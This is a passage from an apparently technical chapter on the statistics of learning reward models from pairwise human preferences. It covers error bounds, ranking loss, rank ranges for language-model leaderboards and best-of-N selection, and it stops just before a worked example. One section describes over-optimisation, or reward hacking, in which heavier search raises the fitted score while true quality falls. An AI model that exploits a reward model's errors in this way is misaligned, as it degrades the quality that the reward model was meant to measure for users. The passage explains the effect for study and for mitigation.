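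The fitted weights can be far from the true ones even when ‖Δ‖_W is small. If w is the smallest eigenvalue of W, the length of Δ can be as large as ‖Δ‖_W/√w. In the example, w is 2, so the length is at most ‖Δ‖_W/√2. In a reward model with thousands of features, some combinations of features hardly differ between the two responses in a pair, so w can be tiny.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, generalize this eigenvalue to a quantity they call connectivity. For the most unfavourable pair of scoring functions, it compares their average disagreement on the training pairs with their average disagreement on the responses that the developer eventually wants to score. When connectivity is low, two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on those responses. For linear scores, connectivity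 is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in score differences is at most a complexity term divided by the connectivity. Their theorem covers neural networks as well as linear scores, but its bound contains a term that falls only as 1/√n, while the squared error in the bound of Zhu and colleagues falls as 1/n.

They also measured connectivity on real data. They froze the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct language model and fitted a separate linear score to its features for each of four public datasets, using 10,000 preference pairs from each. They then tested all four scores on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback.

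| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |

A connectivity of 0.85 × 10⁻⁴ means that, in the worst direction, a root-mean-square error on the training pairs could grow by a factor of roughly 100 on the test pairs. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity did worst. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, because both datasets concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback contains general instructions. The evidence is thin, since there are only four datasets and, within each half of the table, the one with lower connectivity did better. In their synthetic experiments too, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high. One would expect this because connectivity describes the worst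 direction, and the true weights need not lie in that direction.

In this experiment, the fitted scores of the two responses in a pair differed by about 9 to 11. Some of that difference may come from fitting thousands of weights to 10,000 pairs. If the true score differences are nearly as large, 2LR must be at least 10, and the last row of the earlier table applies.

### A limit that no method can beat

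Li and Xu replace L and R with the odds bound B. They assume that under the true weights, no pair in the data has odds more lopsided than B to 1. In the example, B is exp(2), or about 7.4, which is the odds that people choose A over C. B has to cover only the pairs people see, under the true weights, whereas γ must cover every response and every permitted weight vector. The assumption implies that p(1 − p) is at least 1/(4B) for each pair in the data.

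Their lower bound applies to every possible way of estimating the weights. Once n exceeds a modest threshold, the mean squared length of the error, for the least favourable true weights that satisfy the odds bound, is at least a constant times

tr(W⁻¹)/n,

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The threshold is 4·μ·d·log(4m)/log²B, where μ is a measure of balance explained below. In the example it is about 6 choices.

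The reason is that nearby weight vectors produce nearly the same answers. If two candidates θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy n‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_W² = 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two hypotheses can be distinguished from data, is at most 1/8 for all n answers together. If both candidates are equally likely beforehand, someone who sees every answer can guess the true one at most 62.5% of the time. Any estimator must therefore often miss by about half the distance between them. This distance can be largest in the directions that W covers least, since the squared distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue w is 1/(nw). Li and Xu apply the argument to all d eigenvectors at once, and the terms 1/(nw) sum to tr(W⁻¹)/n.

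For 400 choices in the example, tr(W⁻¹)/n is 1/400. With Li and Xu's constants, the error for some true weights has length at least 0.0125 with probability at least 1/15. The typical error, combining the two standard errors, is about 0.135. The guaranteed minimum is therefore about 11 times too low here, and the earlier bound was 56 times too high.

Any such result requires the odds bound. Li and Xu prove that, for any fixed n, the worst-case error of every estimator grows without limit as B does. This fits the earlier finding that a unanimous verdict sets no upper limit on a weight.

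### When the unconstrained estimate is reliable

An analyst may not know R in advance, so Li and Xu study how many choices are needed for the ordinary estimate, with no bound or penalty, to be finite and accurate. This is difficult because the curvature of the likelihood approaches zero as weight vectors get very long. Zhu and colleagues exclude such vectors, but Li and Xu must prove that the estimate is not one of them.

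The condition depends on how evenly the comparisons cover the d directions. For each pair in the data, zᵀW⁻¹z is large if few other choices involve the same direction. Its average over the n choices is d. The coherence level μ is its maximum divided by d, so μ is 1 when coverage is even and larger otherwise. The even split between A/C and B/D gives μ = 1. With 300 choices on A/C and 100 on B/D, μ is 2, and with 399 and 1, it is 200. In the last case the brevity weight depends on a single answer, and separation is certain.

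Li and Xu prove that a unique finite estimate exists with high probability if n is at least a constant times

B³·μ·d^1.5·log³m.

The proof uses the fact that, for the logistic curve, changing a score difference by s shrinks the corresponding p(1 − p) by a factor of at most exp(|s|). So if θ̂ is close to θ* along every direction in the data, the curvature at θ̂ is close to the curvature at θ*, which the odds bound controls. Li and Xu rewrite the zero-gradient condition as a fixed-point equation and show that a solution exists in a small convex region around θ*. Because the likelihood is concave, that solution is the overall maximum. They note that an earlier general result for logistic regression, by Ostrovskii and Bach, required a number of choices proportional to d² instead of d^1.5.

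The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant is unknown. Setting the constant to 1 and dropping the logarithms gives about 1,100 choices in the example. But in the previous section, 50 choices gave a finite estimate 96% of the time, and with 400 the chance of separation is about one in a hundred billion. For a reward model with 4,096 features, d^1.5 alone is about 262,000.

### The linear term and the bias

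Existence does not imply accuracy. To find out when the estimate is also close to the best possible, Li and Xu split its error into

θ̂ − θ* = linear term + bias + remainder.

Let H be the Fisher information per choice at the true weights, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ. The linear term is −H⁻¹∇f(θ*). Its mean over datasets is zero and its covariance matrix is H⁻¹/n, so its standard errors are exactly those given by the usual large-sample formula. The bias is a fixed vector that arises because the likelihood is not symmetric around its peak. It shrinks as 1/n, faster than the linear term's 1/√n, so it matters mainly in small samples.

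When a pair alone determines one weight, as in the example, the bias in its estimated score difference is

(2p − 1)/(2k·p(1 − p)),

where k is the number of answers on that pair and p is the probability of choosing the better response. With 200 answers on A and C this is 0.018, which raises the accuracy weight by 0.009 on average. The brevity weight rises by 0.003. Both shifts are small next to standard errors of 0.11 and 0.08, and both make the weights too large, so the fitted model slightly overstates how consistent people are.

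The bias can matter more with many features, because contributions from many pairs may add up in the same direction. In the worst case, it changes the score difference of some pair by up to about Bμd^1.5/n. The corresponding error from the linear term is about √(Bμd·log m/n). The two errors are equal when n is about Bμd²/log m. So although d^1.5 choices, times the other factors, are enough for a finite estimate, the theory may require d² (about 17 million with 4,096 features) before every score difference in the data is as accurate as the lower bound permits.

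The condition for bounding the overall length of the error depends on how evenly H⁻¹ spreads the uncertainty across directions. Li and Xu measure this by the effective rank of H⁻¹, which is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. The effective rank is d if the data measure all directions equally well, and close to 1 if a single poorly measured direction accounts for most of the error. The condition contains a term proportional to d² divided by the effective rank, so the term grows no faster than d^1.5 if the effective rank is at least √d, but grows like d² if the effective rank stays close to 1. Once the condition holds, the squared length of the error is at most a constant times tr(H⁻¹)·log d/n, which matches the lower bound except for the logarithm and powers of B.

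This bound depends on the sum over all directions, while the earlier bounds for constrained estimates depend on the worst direction. According to Li and Xu, the earlier bounds amount to a squared error of about B·d/n times the largest eigenvalue of H⁻¹, as though all d directions were as badly measured as the worst. With 100 features, if 99 eigenvalues of H⁻¹ are 1 and the last is 100, the trace is 199, while d times the largest eigenvalue is 10,000. The new bound on the squared error is then about 50 times smaller, even before counting the factor B. A nearly singular H still increases the error, but it does not by itself increase the number of choices the theorem requires. For small n, the constrained bound has the advantage of holding at every sample size, while the unconstrained one applies only after n passes the threshold.

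### Simulations

Li and Xu tested these predictions by simulating answers from known weights, with 3,000 trials for every design and sample size. They made the test hard on purpose. One direction received far less coverage than the rest (1/49 as much with 50 features), and the true weights pointed mostly along it. With 50 features, the results were as follows:

| Number of choices | Behaviour of the maximum-likelihood estimate |
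|---|---|
| up to 150 | no finite estimate in most trials |
| 150 to 450 | finite in more and more trials, but with large errors from the remainder |
| 450 to 900 | the remainder is now smaller than the bias, and the error falls quickly |
| 1,650 and above | the error nearly equals the large-sample standard error |

For comparison, d^1.5 is 354 and d² is 2,500. A finite estimate became almost certain before n reached 354, so the threshold was conservative here. Reaching full accuracy took several times as many choices. The table somewhat understates the errors because it leaves out the trials in which no finite estimate existed.

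The weak direction caused much of this. In a separate calculation, Li and Xu found the number of choices at which the bias equals the large-sample standard error. When the candidate pairs covered all 50 directions equally, this number was about d^0.72, or 17 choices, which is too few to fit the model, so the bias was never the main problem. With a weak direction and true weights that leaned towards it, the number rose to as much as d^1.39, or about 230 choices.

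A second test used more realistic questions, taken from a survey in which employees at the University of California, Davis, chose between pairs of flights that differed in price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. Li and Xu kept 367 respondents, who had made 1,835 choices about flights to Washington and 2,202 about flights to London. They gave each of the four flight features a base weight and an adjustment for each of five facts about the traveller, such as age and preferred airport, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 weights. They fitted these to the real answers with Firth's correction, rescaled them so that the odds never exceeded exp(3), or about 20 to 1, and then simulated new answers. Because the answers were simulated, the test can evaluate the estimator but cannot show whether real travellers follow the logistic model.

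With 24 to 48 choices, the estimate almost never existed. By 192 it nearly always did, but its error remained well above the large-sample standard error until n passed about 250. Between 55 and 295 choices, the root-mean-square error was clearly larger than the median error, so a minority of datasets produced badly wrong weights. The bias was small throughout, and most of the excess error came from the higher-order remainder. The theoretical threshold, again with its constant set to 1 and without logarithms, would be at least 950,000 choices, including a factor of about 8,000 from B³. The exponent of d in these theorems may be informative, but the thresholds they give are not a practical guide to sample size.

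Firth's correction did better in both tests. On the flight questions, its error fell steadily from 128 choices onwards and was close to the large-sample standard error at 576 (d²). Li and Xu recommend it as the more reliable default for small samples. They conjecture that about d^1.5 choices are enough for its error to reach the lower bound. But they know of no finite-sample error bounds for it when there are many features, so it currently has the weakest guarantees of the estimators tested.

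### Choices without noise

All the errors so far fall as 1/√n, because they come from averaging noisy answers. If people always chose the response with the higher score, the errors could fall as 1/n.

Without noise, an answer reveals only which side of the boundary θ·z = 0 contains θ*. Doubling the weights changes no choice, so only the direction of θ* has meaning. Suppose each of 400 pairs has a feature difference z in a random direction in the plane. The boundaries divide the circle of possible directions into small arcs, and the answers show which arc contains the direction of θ*. On average that arc is 360/401, or about 0.9, degrees wide, and four times as many pairs would make it about a quarter as wide. With noise, the direction estimated from 400 choices on A/C and B/D has a standard error of 4.4 degrees, and four times as many choices would only halve it.

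The error shrinks faster without noise because near-ties become more informative. In the logistic model, an answer about two almost equal responses is close to a coin flip, so the analyst must average many of them. Without noise, a single such answer shows which side of a boundary θ* lies on, and that boundary passes very near θ*. The error therefore depends on the closest of n boundaries rather than on an average over n answers. The pairs must also vary. If 400 people who never err compare only A with C and B with D, their answers show only that both weights are positive.

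Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, prove a 1/n rate in a related setting. Their learner sees n pairs of random draws from an unknown distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and is told which draw in each pair is more probable under that distribution. Any parameter value that agrees with every answer has an error of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on 1/n. For normal distributions in d dimensions, the upper bound is about d^1.5/n once n is much larger than d². Their simulations, with up to 10,000 pairs, show the faster 1/n rate in one dimension. In 20 dimensions, an arbitrary parameter value that agreed with the answers did badly when n was small, but the agreeing value that made the observed draws most probable did well at every n tested.

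The result does not carry over directly to ranking responses, because it assumes that the pairs are drawn from the distribution the learner wants to estimate. The draws therefore carry information about the unknown parameter, which also determines the preferences. Jourdan and colleagues show that even with noise-free answers, minimizing the usual logistic loss leaves an error of order 1/√n, because that loss does not force the estimate to agree with every answer. When they added logistic noise to the preferences, the faster rate disappeared, and the preferences improved only the constant in front of 1/√n. Real human choices, such as those of InstructGPT's labelers, are also noisy.

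## From errors in the weights to errors in the order

A developer who only wants a ranking can tolerate errors in the weights as long as the order is correct. The ranking loss, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of responses that the estimated ranking puts in the wrong order. If the fit swaps the two weights of the running example, giving (0.5, 1), the estimated order is B, A, C, D and the ranking loss is 2 out of a possible 6. With many prompts, the loss is the sum over prompts, because only responses to the same prompt are comparable.

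### The margin argument

Let z be the features of the better response in a pair minus those of the worse one. The margin, z·θ*, is then positive. The estimated scores differ by

z·θ̂ = margin + z·(θ̂ − θ*).

The pair comes out in the wrong order only if the last term is negative and larger in size than the margin. If it exactly cancels the margin, the responses tie. A positive last term widens the gap, so the order stays correct however large the error is.

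The previous section bounded the weight error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_W, where W is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the choices. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts that bound into one for a single pair:

|z·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ √(zᵀW⁻¹z) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_W.

W is the Fisher information per choice without the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the first term on the right is the length of z measured by the inverse of the information. It is large when few of the choices bear on the difference between these two responses. Inserting the bound of Zhu and colleagues for the second term shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fit orders a pair correctly if

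n > C²·(d + log(1/δ))·zᵀW⁻¹z / (γ²·margin²).

Halving the margin quadruples the number of choices needed. For A and B in the example, zᵀW⁻¹z is 1 and the margin is 0.5. The version of the bound with no unknown constant requires 1.8 million choices to keep the chance of a wrong order below 10%, but about 50 are enough in reality.

Most of this excess comes from γ, but the Cauchy-Schwarz step adds to it because the inequality covers every z, including the one that points in the same direction as the error. For a pair fixed in advance, the large-sample variance of the estimated score difference is zᵀH⁻¹z/n, where H is the Fisher information per choice, and there is no separate factor of d. In a reward model with 4,096 features, the step can therefore overstate the number of choices needed by a factor of thousands.

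### The chance of a wrong order in the example

Suppose again that half of the readers compare A with C and the other half compare B with D. With 50 choices in total, the estimated score difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.38. The margin is 1.31 standard errors, so under a normal approximation the estimated order of A and B is wrong 9.5% of the time. With 400 choices, the standard error falls to 0.135, the margin is 3.7 standard errors, and the chance of a wrong order is about 1 in 10,000.

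In this example, the fit puts A above B when more readers prefer A to C than prefer B to D, so we can check these figures against the exact chance of an ordering error, calculated from two binomial distributions. The table gives both calculations for 50 choices and counts a tie as half an error.

| Pair | Margin | Wrong order, normal approximation | Wrong order, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
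| D and C | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| B and D | 1.0 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 150 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 800,000 |
| A and D | 1.5 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |

The normal approximation works well for pairs that are likely to be ranked in the wrong order, but badly for pairs that are not. Even with 400 choices, it gives nearly twice the exact chance of misordering A and B, which is about 1 in 18,000. In other cases it may underestimate the chance. It also doesn't account for separation, which leaves 4% of datasets of this size without a finite estimate, and it becomes unreliable when there are many features relative to the number of choices.

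A and C have the widest margin, but the approximation gives them a higher chance of error than A and D, because their score difference depends only on the accuracy weight, the less precise of the two weights. A and B have the same feature difference as D and C, so the fit gets both pairs right or both wrong.

### Bounds on the ranking loss

The expected ranking loss is the sum of these chances over all pairs. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, bound it for people who rank K responses at a time, with K = 2 for ordinary choices:

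expected ranking loss ≤ Σ exp(d − margin²·n/(C·K⁴·d)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. They assume that feature vectors and weights have length at most 1, which turns γ into a constant, and they adopt Zhu and colleagues' condition that the weights sum to zero. They also choose the comparisons by a plan that keeps zᵀW⁻¹z at or below d for every pair when K = 2 (a later section describes the plan). The proof is then short. By the Cauchy-Schwarz step, a pair can be in the wrong order only if the squared weight error exceeds margin²/d. Setting the bound on the squared weight error, C·K⁴·(d + log(1/δ))/n, equal to margin²/d and solving for δ gives the term in the sum.

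For longer lists, the printed proof omits a factor of K(K − 1)/2 that appears in the same paper's bound on prediction error. Restoring it replaces K⁴ with something closer to K⁶. When K = 2, the factor is 1, so the result for choices between two responses doesn't change.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a term in the sum is informative only when its exponent is negative, which requires n to exceed C·K⁴·d²/margin². With 36 features and a margin of 0.5, that is about 5,200 choices even if C·K⁴ is set to 1. At twice that threshold, the term is exp(−36), or about 2 in 10 quadrillion. The bound falls more abruptly than real error rates do because of the +d in the exponent, which comes from bounding the error in all directions at once. Mukherjee and colleagues show this for data in which people give each response a numerical grade instead of making choices. For graded data, a direct proof for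 each pair yields 2·Σ exp(−margin²·n/(8d)), while a proof using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality adds 2d to the exponent. They have no direct proof for choices and no matching lower bound for either kind of data.

A developer may be willing to accept a few wrong pairs. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, give a result for this case. Their main subject is a model in which people compare two items on only some of their features, but the result includes the ordinary logistic preference model as a special case. List the margins of all pairs from smallest to largest, and let αₖ be the k-th smallest. If the pairs that people see are drawn uniformly at random, the ranking loss is at most k − 1 with probability 1 − δ once n exceeds two thresholds that do not depend on the margins and a third that does:

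n ≥ C·L²·exp(2b)·(β²d + β√d)·log(4d/δ) / (αₖ²·w²).

Here L is the length of the longest feature vector, b is the largest true score difference in any pair, β is the largest entry in any feature difference, and w is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of zzᵀ over all pairs. When n is this large, every score difference has an error below αₖ, so by the same margin argument, only the k − 1 pairs with smaller margins can be in the wrong order.

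The six margins in the example are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. With C left out, the formula gives about 29,000 choices for a 90% probability of a fully correct order, while the normal approximation gives about 70. Accepting up to two wrong pairs replaces α₁ = 0.5 with α₃ = 1, which cuts the number of choices from the formula to a quarter.

### Near-ties

Suppose a fifth response F = (1.5, 1.1) joins the example. Its true score is 2.05, just above B's 2.0. After 400 choices, the standard error of the estimated difference between F and B is 0.09, larger than the margin of 0.05, so the fit puts them in the wrong order 29% of the time. It almost certainly orders every other pair correctly. Reducing the 29% to 1% would take about 7,000 choices. In Bower and Balzano's formula, a perfect order takes 81 times as many choices as an order with at most one wrong pair, because the smallest margin is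 0.05 and the next is 0.45.

Longer lists contain more pairs with close scores. Suppose 100 responses have scores spaced evenly over a range of 2, and every estimated score difference has a standard error of 0.1, which is small compared with those in the previous section. Neighbours are then 0.02 apart, and the fit reverses any given neighbouring pair 42% of the time. The expected ranking loss is about 170 out of 4,950 pairs, and 97% of it comes from the 17% of pairs with margins below 0.2. More than 96% of pairs are in the right order, so the ranking is good by most measures, but the chance that the whole order is right is practically zero. Four times as many choices would reduce the loss only to about 75.

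Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no method can avoid this pattern when each item has its own free score. They assume roughly equal gaps between neighbouring scores. The result depends on the gap multiplied by the average number of comparisons per pair, at least when the gap is not much smaller than one over the number of items. If this product is well above 1, there is enough data to distinguish neighbours, and the ranking loss falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. The exponent for two neighbours grows with the number of comparisons, the square of the gap between them and the number of opponents with similar scores. If the product is below 1, the best achievable loss per item is about one over the square root of the product, up to a constant factor and capped at the number of items. With a product of 0.01, for example, items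 end up roughly ten places from their correct positions. Sorting then amounts to estimating positions on a continuous scale, and its error shrinks at the same slow rate as the error in the weights.

The exponential bound of Mukherjee and colleagues is therefore useful only when the smallest margin is large compared with the errors. If two responses have a much smaller margin, the bound on the probability of ordering them wrongly stays above 1.

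A method can have larger prediction error but lower ranking loss for reasons other than near-ties. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated choices between two answers to each of 400 questions, with 36 features, and compared several ways of choosing which questions to ask. Under one, the largest squared error in any score difference averaged 16, and the fit put 10.7% of pairs in the wrong order. Under another, the largest squared error averaged 31, but the fit put 10.3% of pairs in the wrong order. The largest error doesn't affect the order if it falls on a pair with a wide margin or exaggerates a real difference.

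### Which orderings the data support

The results so far depend on the true margins, which an analyst does not know. After collecting the human choices, the analyst can work out in three steps, starting from the fitted weights, which orderings those choices support.

The first uses the large-sample distribution of the weights. If Ĥ is the Fisher information per choice at the fitted weights, the standard error of the estimated score difference z·θ̂ is √(zᵀĤ⁻¹z/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

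The second allows for the number of pairs. Each interval misses its true value 5% of the time, so with many pairs, at least one interval will probably miss. Replacing 1.96 with a suitably larger number c makes all the intervals contain their true values at once 95% of the time. To find c, a computer can draw many error vectors from the normal distribution with covariance Ĥ⁻¹/n and record the largest ratio of error to standard error over all pairs in each draw. The value that 95% of these largest ratios stay below is c. In the example, c is 2.38. Dividing the 5% equally among the six pairs would give 2.64, which is too cautious because the six differences depend on only two weights.

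The third step uses the intervals to find a range of possible ranks for each response. If the interval for a pair excludes zero, the order of that pair is resolved. A response's best possible rank is one more than the number of responses resolved as above it, and its worst is m minus the number resolved as below it. If every interval contains its true value, every resolved pair is in the right order, so every range contains the response's true rank.

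Suppose the fit to 150 choices returns the true weights. For A and B, the ordinary interval runs from 0.07 to 0.93 and excludes zero, but the simultaneous interval runs from −0.03 to 1.03 and includes it. The simultaneous intervals exclude zero for every other pair except D and C, which have the same feature difference as A and B. A and B therefore each hold rank 1 or 2, and D and C each hold rank 3 or 4. An analyst who cares about only one response needs intervals for only the m − 1 pairs that include it, which can give a narrower range of possible ranks.

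These ranges tend to be wider than necessary, because an interval can miss its true value without changing any count. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that the true rank was almost always inside the range in simulations for a model in which people's preferences differ.

Comparing separate intervals for two responses' scores takes many more choices than using one interval for the difference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that attach an interval to each score, counts a predicted preference as confident only if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. After 400 choices in the example, the 95% interval is 2.04 to 2.96 for A's score and 1.62 to 2.38 for B's. These intervals overlap, even though the difference between the scores is 3.7 standard errors from zero. An accuracy weight that is too high raises both scores, and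 much of that shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. At the ordinary 95% level, telling A and B apart takes about 110 choices with an interval for the difference and about 1,100 with separate intervals.

### Rankings of language models

In most published work with rank ranges, the items are language models, each of which gives thousands of answers. The data come largely from Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models.

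In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) let the ranking vary with the prompt. Each model's score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the prompt's features, with separate weights for every model. The fit is again a logistic regression. They prove that, for a fixed number of models and features, the intervals and rank ranges have the intended coverage as the number of choices grows. They warn that ranges built from separate score intervals can be far too wide. They also warn against refitting the regression to resampled data and recording how each rank varies, because a rank jumps when two scores cross and the resulting ranges can miss the true rank too often.

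They applied the method to ten models in a dataset of about 140,000 Arena choices, with ten tags for the type of prompt. Here are the estimated ranks and 95% ranges of four of the models, for prompts with a single tag:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
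| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Many of the ranges cover more than half of the table, so the estimated order within a column is often little better than a guess. But some differences are clear. Grok-4's range was rank 10 alone for a combination of tags describing complex coding, and rank 1 alone for a combination describing creative tasks.

Each range in the table holds for a single model and tag. The full set has 100 ranges, so up to five could be expected to miss the true value, and an entry picked out afterwards because it is striking deserves less confidence than its stated level. The analysis also splits multi-turn conversations into separate choices and treats them as independent. If answers within a conversation tend to agree, the correct ranges are wider.

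A second analysis used simultaneous ranges for five older models and about 55,000 choices, with prompt length as the only feature. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), the analysis ranked one version of GPT-4 first, another second and Vicuna-7b last. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 took ranks 3 and 4, but their order was unclear. Above 1,127 tokens, every model could hold any rank from 1 to 5, because the effects of length on the five models were too similar to tell apart.

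These intervals assume that the logistic model is right, and how a site picks its pairs can make that assumption matter more. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study sites that use earlier human choices to decide which two models to show next. If no set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities, an ordinary fit gives more weight to the pairs that people saw most, so a different policy for picking pairs could produce a different ranking even with unlimited data. To correct for this, they weight each choice by one over the probability with which the site picked that pair. They also use a language model to judge answers that no person has rated, and correct its bias with the human choices.

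The test used ten models and 10,000 simulated human choices per trial. A reward model scored real answers from the models, and the simulated person chose the answer with the higher score or declared a tie. The policy usually compared models near the top and picked a random pair 10% of the time. Each of the 45 score differences had an interval meant to hold 90% of the time. The worst interval held only 40% of the time with an ordinary fit and 88% with the weights. Under an imitation of the policy that Arena described in 2025, the worst interval held 72% of the time with the ordinary fit.

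A separate test measured how often the best of the ten models could be identified. Randomly chosen pairs were enough in 38% of trials. Collecting choices on models that could still be first raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. Recovering the full order was harder. Under the policy that favoured the top models, the estimated ranking of all ten was exactly right in 29% of trials without the judge and 36% with it. Real leaderboards can be even less certain. Sargent and colleagues note that the first-place model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank range of 1 to 29.

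### What carries over to single responses

The same calculation applies to a reward model with fixed features, which is the same kind of logistic regression, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An analyst can put the feature difference of any two responses into the formula for the standard error, even if no one has read either response, and build ranges of ranks for a new prompt's responses as in the example. If a response differs from the others in a direction that the comparisons barely covered, its interval is wide.

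The number of choices needed grows slowly with the number of prompts covered at once. Ranking four responses to each of 10,000 prompts involves 60,000 pairs. Dividing the 5% error probability equally among them raises the multiplier from 1.96 to only 4.9, so resolving a given margin takes about six times as many choices as for a single pair.

The amount of data that the large-sample theory requires is a bigger obstacle. Avelar Menendez and colleagues fit 110 parameters, before the constraints that fix the zero points, to about 140,000 choices. A reward model may have 4,096 weights. With that many, the results of Li and Xu may require around 17 million choices for the usual standard errors to be reliable. A developer with fewer choices can compute the same intervals, but no theorem described here guarantees that they hold.

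A model on a leaderboard also has its own constant, which absorbs whatever the prompt features leave out. A single response has no such constant, so when two responses have the same features, their estimated difference and its standard error are both exactly zero. If the features differ slightly, the interval for the difference can be very narrow and lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. The intervals account for the limited number of choices but not for missing features.

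## Picking the single best response

Many systems use only the top-ranked response. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest fitted score. The relevant error is the shortfall, which is the true score of the best available response minus that of the response returned. Confusing two near-equal responses causes only a small shortfall. After 50 choices in the running example, the fit puts B above A about one time in 11, but the shortfall is then only 0.5, so the expected shortfall is about 0.05. Large shortfalls involve responses whose fitted scores are far too high, and choosing the highest fitted score tends to select such responses.

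### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose N responses have the same true score, and their fitted scores have independent normal errors with mean zero. The highest fitted score then exceeds the true score by an average of 1.5 standard errors when N is 10, 2.5 when N is 100, and 3.2 when N is 1,000.

Picking the response with the highest fitted score is less reliable when some scores have much larger errors than others. Suppose 90 of 100 responses resemble the training data and have a standard error of 0.1. The other 10 have unusual features, a standard error of 1 and a true score one point lower. The root-mean-square error over all 100 is only 0.33, but one of the 10 worse responses gets the highest fitted score about two-thirds of the time. If the system first subtracts two standard errors from each score, this happens about 1% of the time.

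In the logistic preference model, the errors in the responses' scores are not independent, because they all come from the same d estimated weights. A search over many responses therefore tends to pick ones whose features line up with the error in θ̂. For any one response, the error is usually within two standard errors. Over all possible feature vectors, the largest overestimate is about √d times the standard error for that response, or 64 standard errors with 4,096 features. Reinforcement learning searches much more widely than best-of-N sampling, so it can get closer to this limit.

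AI researchers call the result over-optimisation, or reward hacking. As the search becomes more intensive, the fitted score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then falls. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) credits Leo Gao and co-workers with establishing this pattern by using a stronger reward model to measure true quality.

### An error that more choices do not fix

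Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the fitted score fails however large n is. There is one prompt with four responses, whose features are a₁ = (1, 1, 0), a₂ = (1, 0, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 0) and a₄ = (0, 1, 0). The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so the true scores are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and a₄ is best. (The third feature is always zero. Its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero.)

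Of the n choices, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. These choices determine θ₂ very precisely. The remaining choice, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about θ₁. The person who makes it prefers a₂, the worse response, with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

When that happens, the data are separated in the direction of θ₁, and the estimate θ̂₁ is as large as the bound on the weights allows. With R = 2 and θ̂₂ near its true value, θ̂₁ is about 1.36 instead of −1. A positive θ̂₁ puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, so the system returns a₁ or a₂, with a shortfall of at least 1. For large n, the expected shortfall is about 0.27. The theorem gives the weaker figure of 0.1 because its proof also requires an event of probability one half to occur, although this is unnecessary.

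A small average error does not rule out a wrong sign for θ̂₁. With n = 10,000, the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the pairs in the data is about 0.03 even when the sign is wrong, because only one pair in 10,000 involves θ₁. The example depends on an unusual design, in which only one question is about a₂ and a₃ however large n gets. If 100 of the 10,000 choices were about that pair, the chance that most of those 100 favored a₂ would be below one in a million.

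### Subtracting the uncertainty

The pessimistic rule scores each response by its worst case over the weight vectors that are plausible given the data. These vectors form a confidence set, which contains every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_W ≤ r, where the radius r comes from the error bound for the fitted weights θ̂. The score is the smallest value of θ·u over this set, where u = φ − v and v is a fixed reference vector.

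To find it, write θ = θ̂ + Δ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Δ·u ≥ −‖Δ‖_W·√(uᵀW⁻¹u) ≥ −r·√(uᵀW⁻¹u),

and the choice Δ = −r·W⁻¹u/√(uᵀW⁻¹u) attains this limit. Therefore

pessimistic score = θ̂·u − r·√(uᵀW⁻¹u).

As in the margin argument, the square root is large when few comparisons give information about u. When W is not invertible, W + λI again replaces it. If the Fisher information is used instead of W, the penalty becomes a multiple of the standard error of θ̂·u.

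Here is the four-response example with n = 10,000, v = 0 and a penalty of two standard errors, in the case where the single answer favours a₂:

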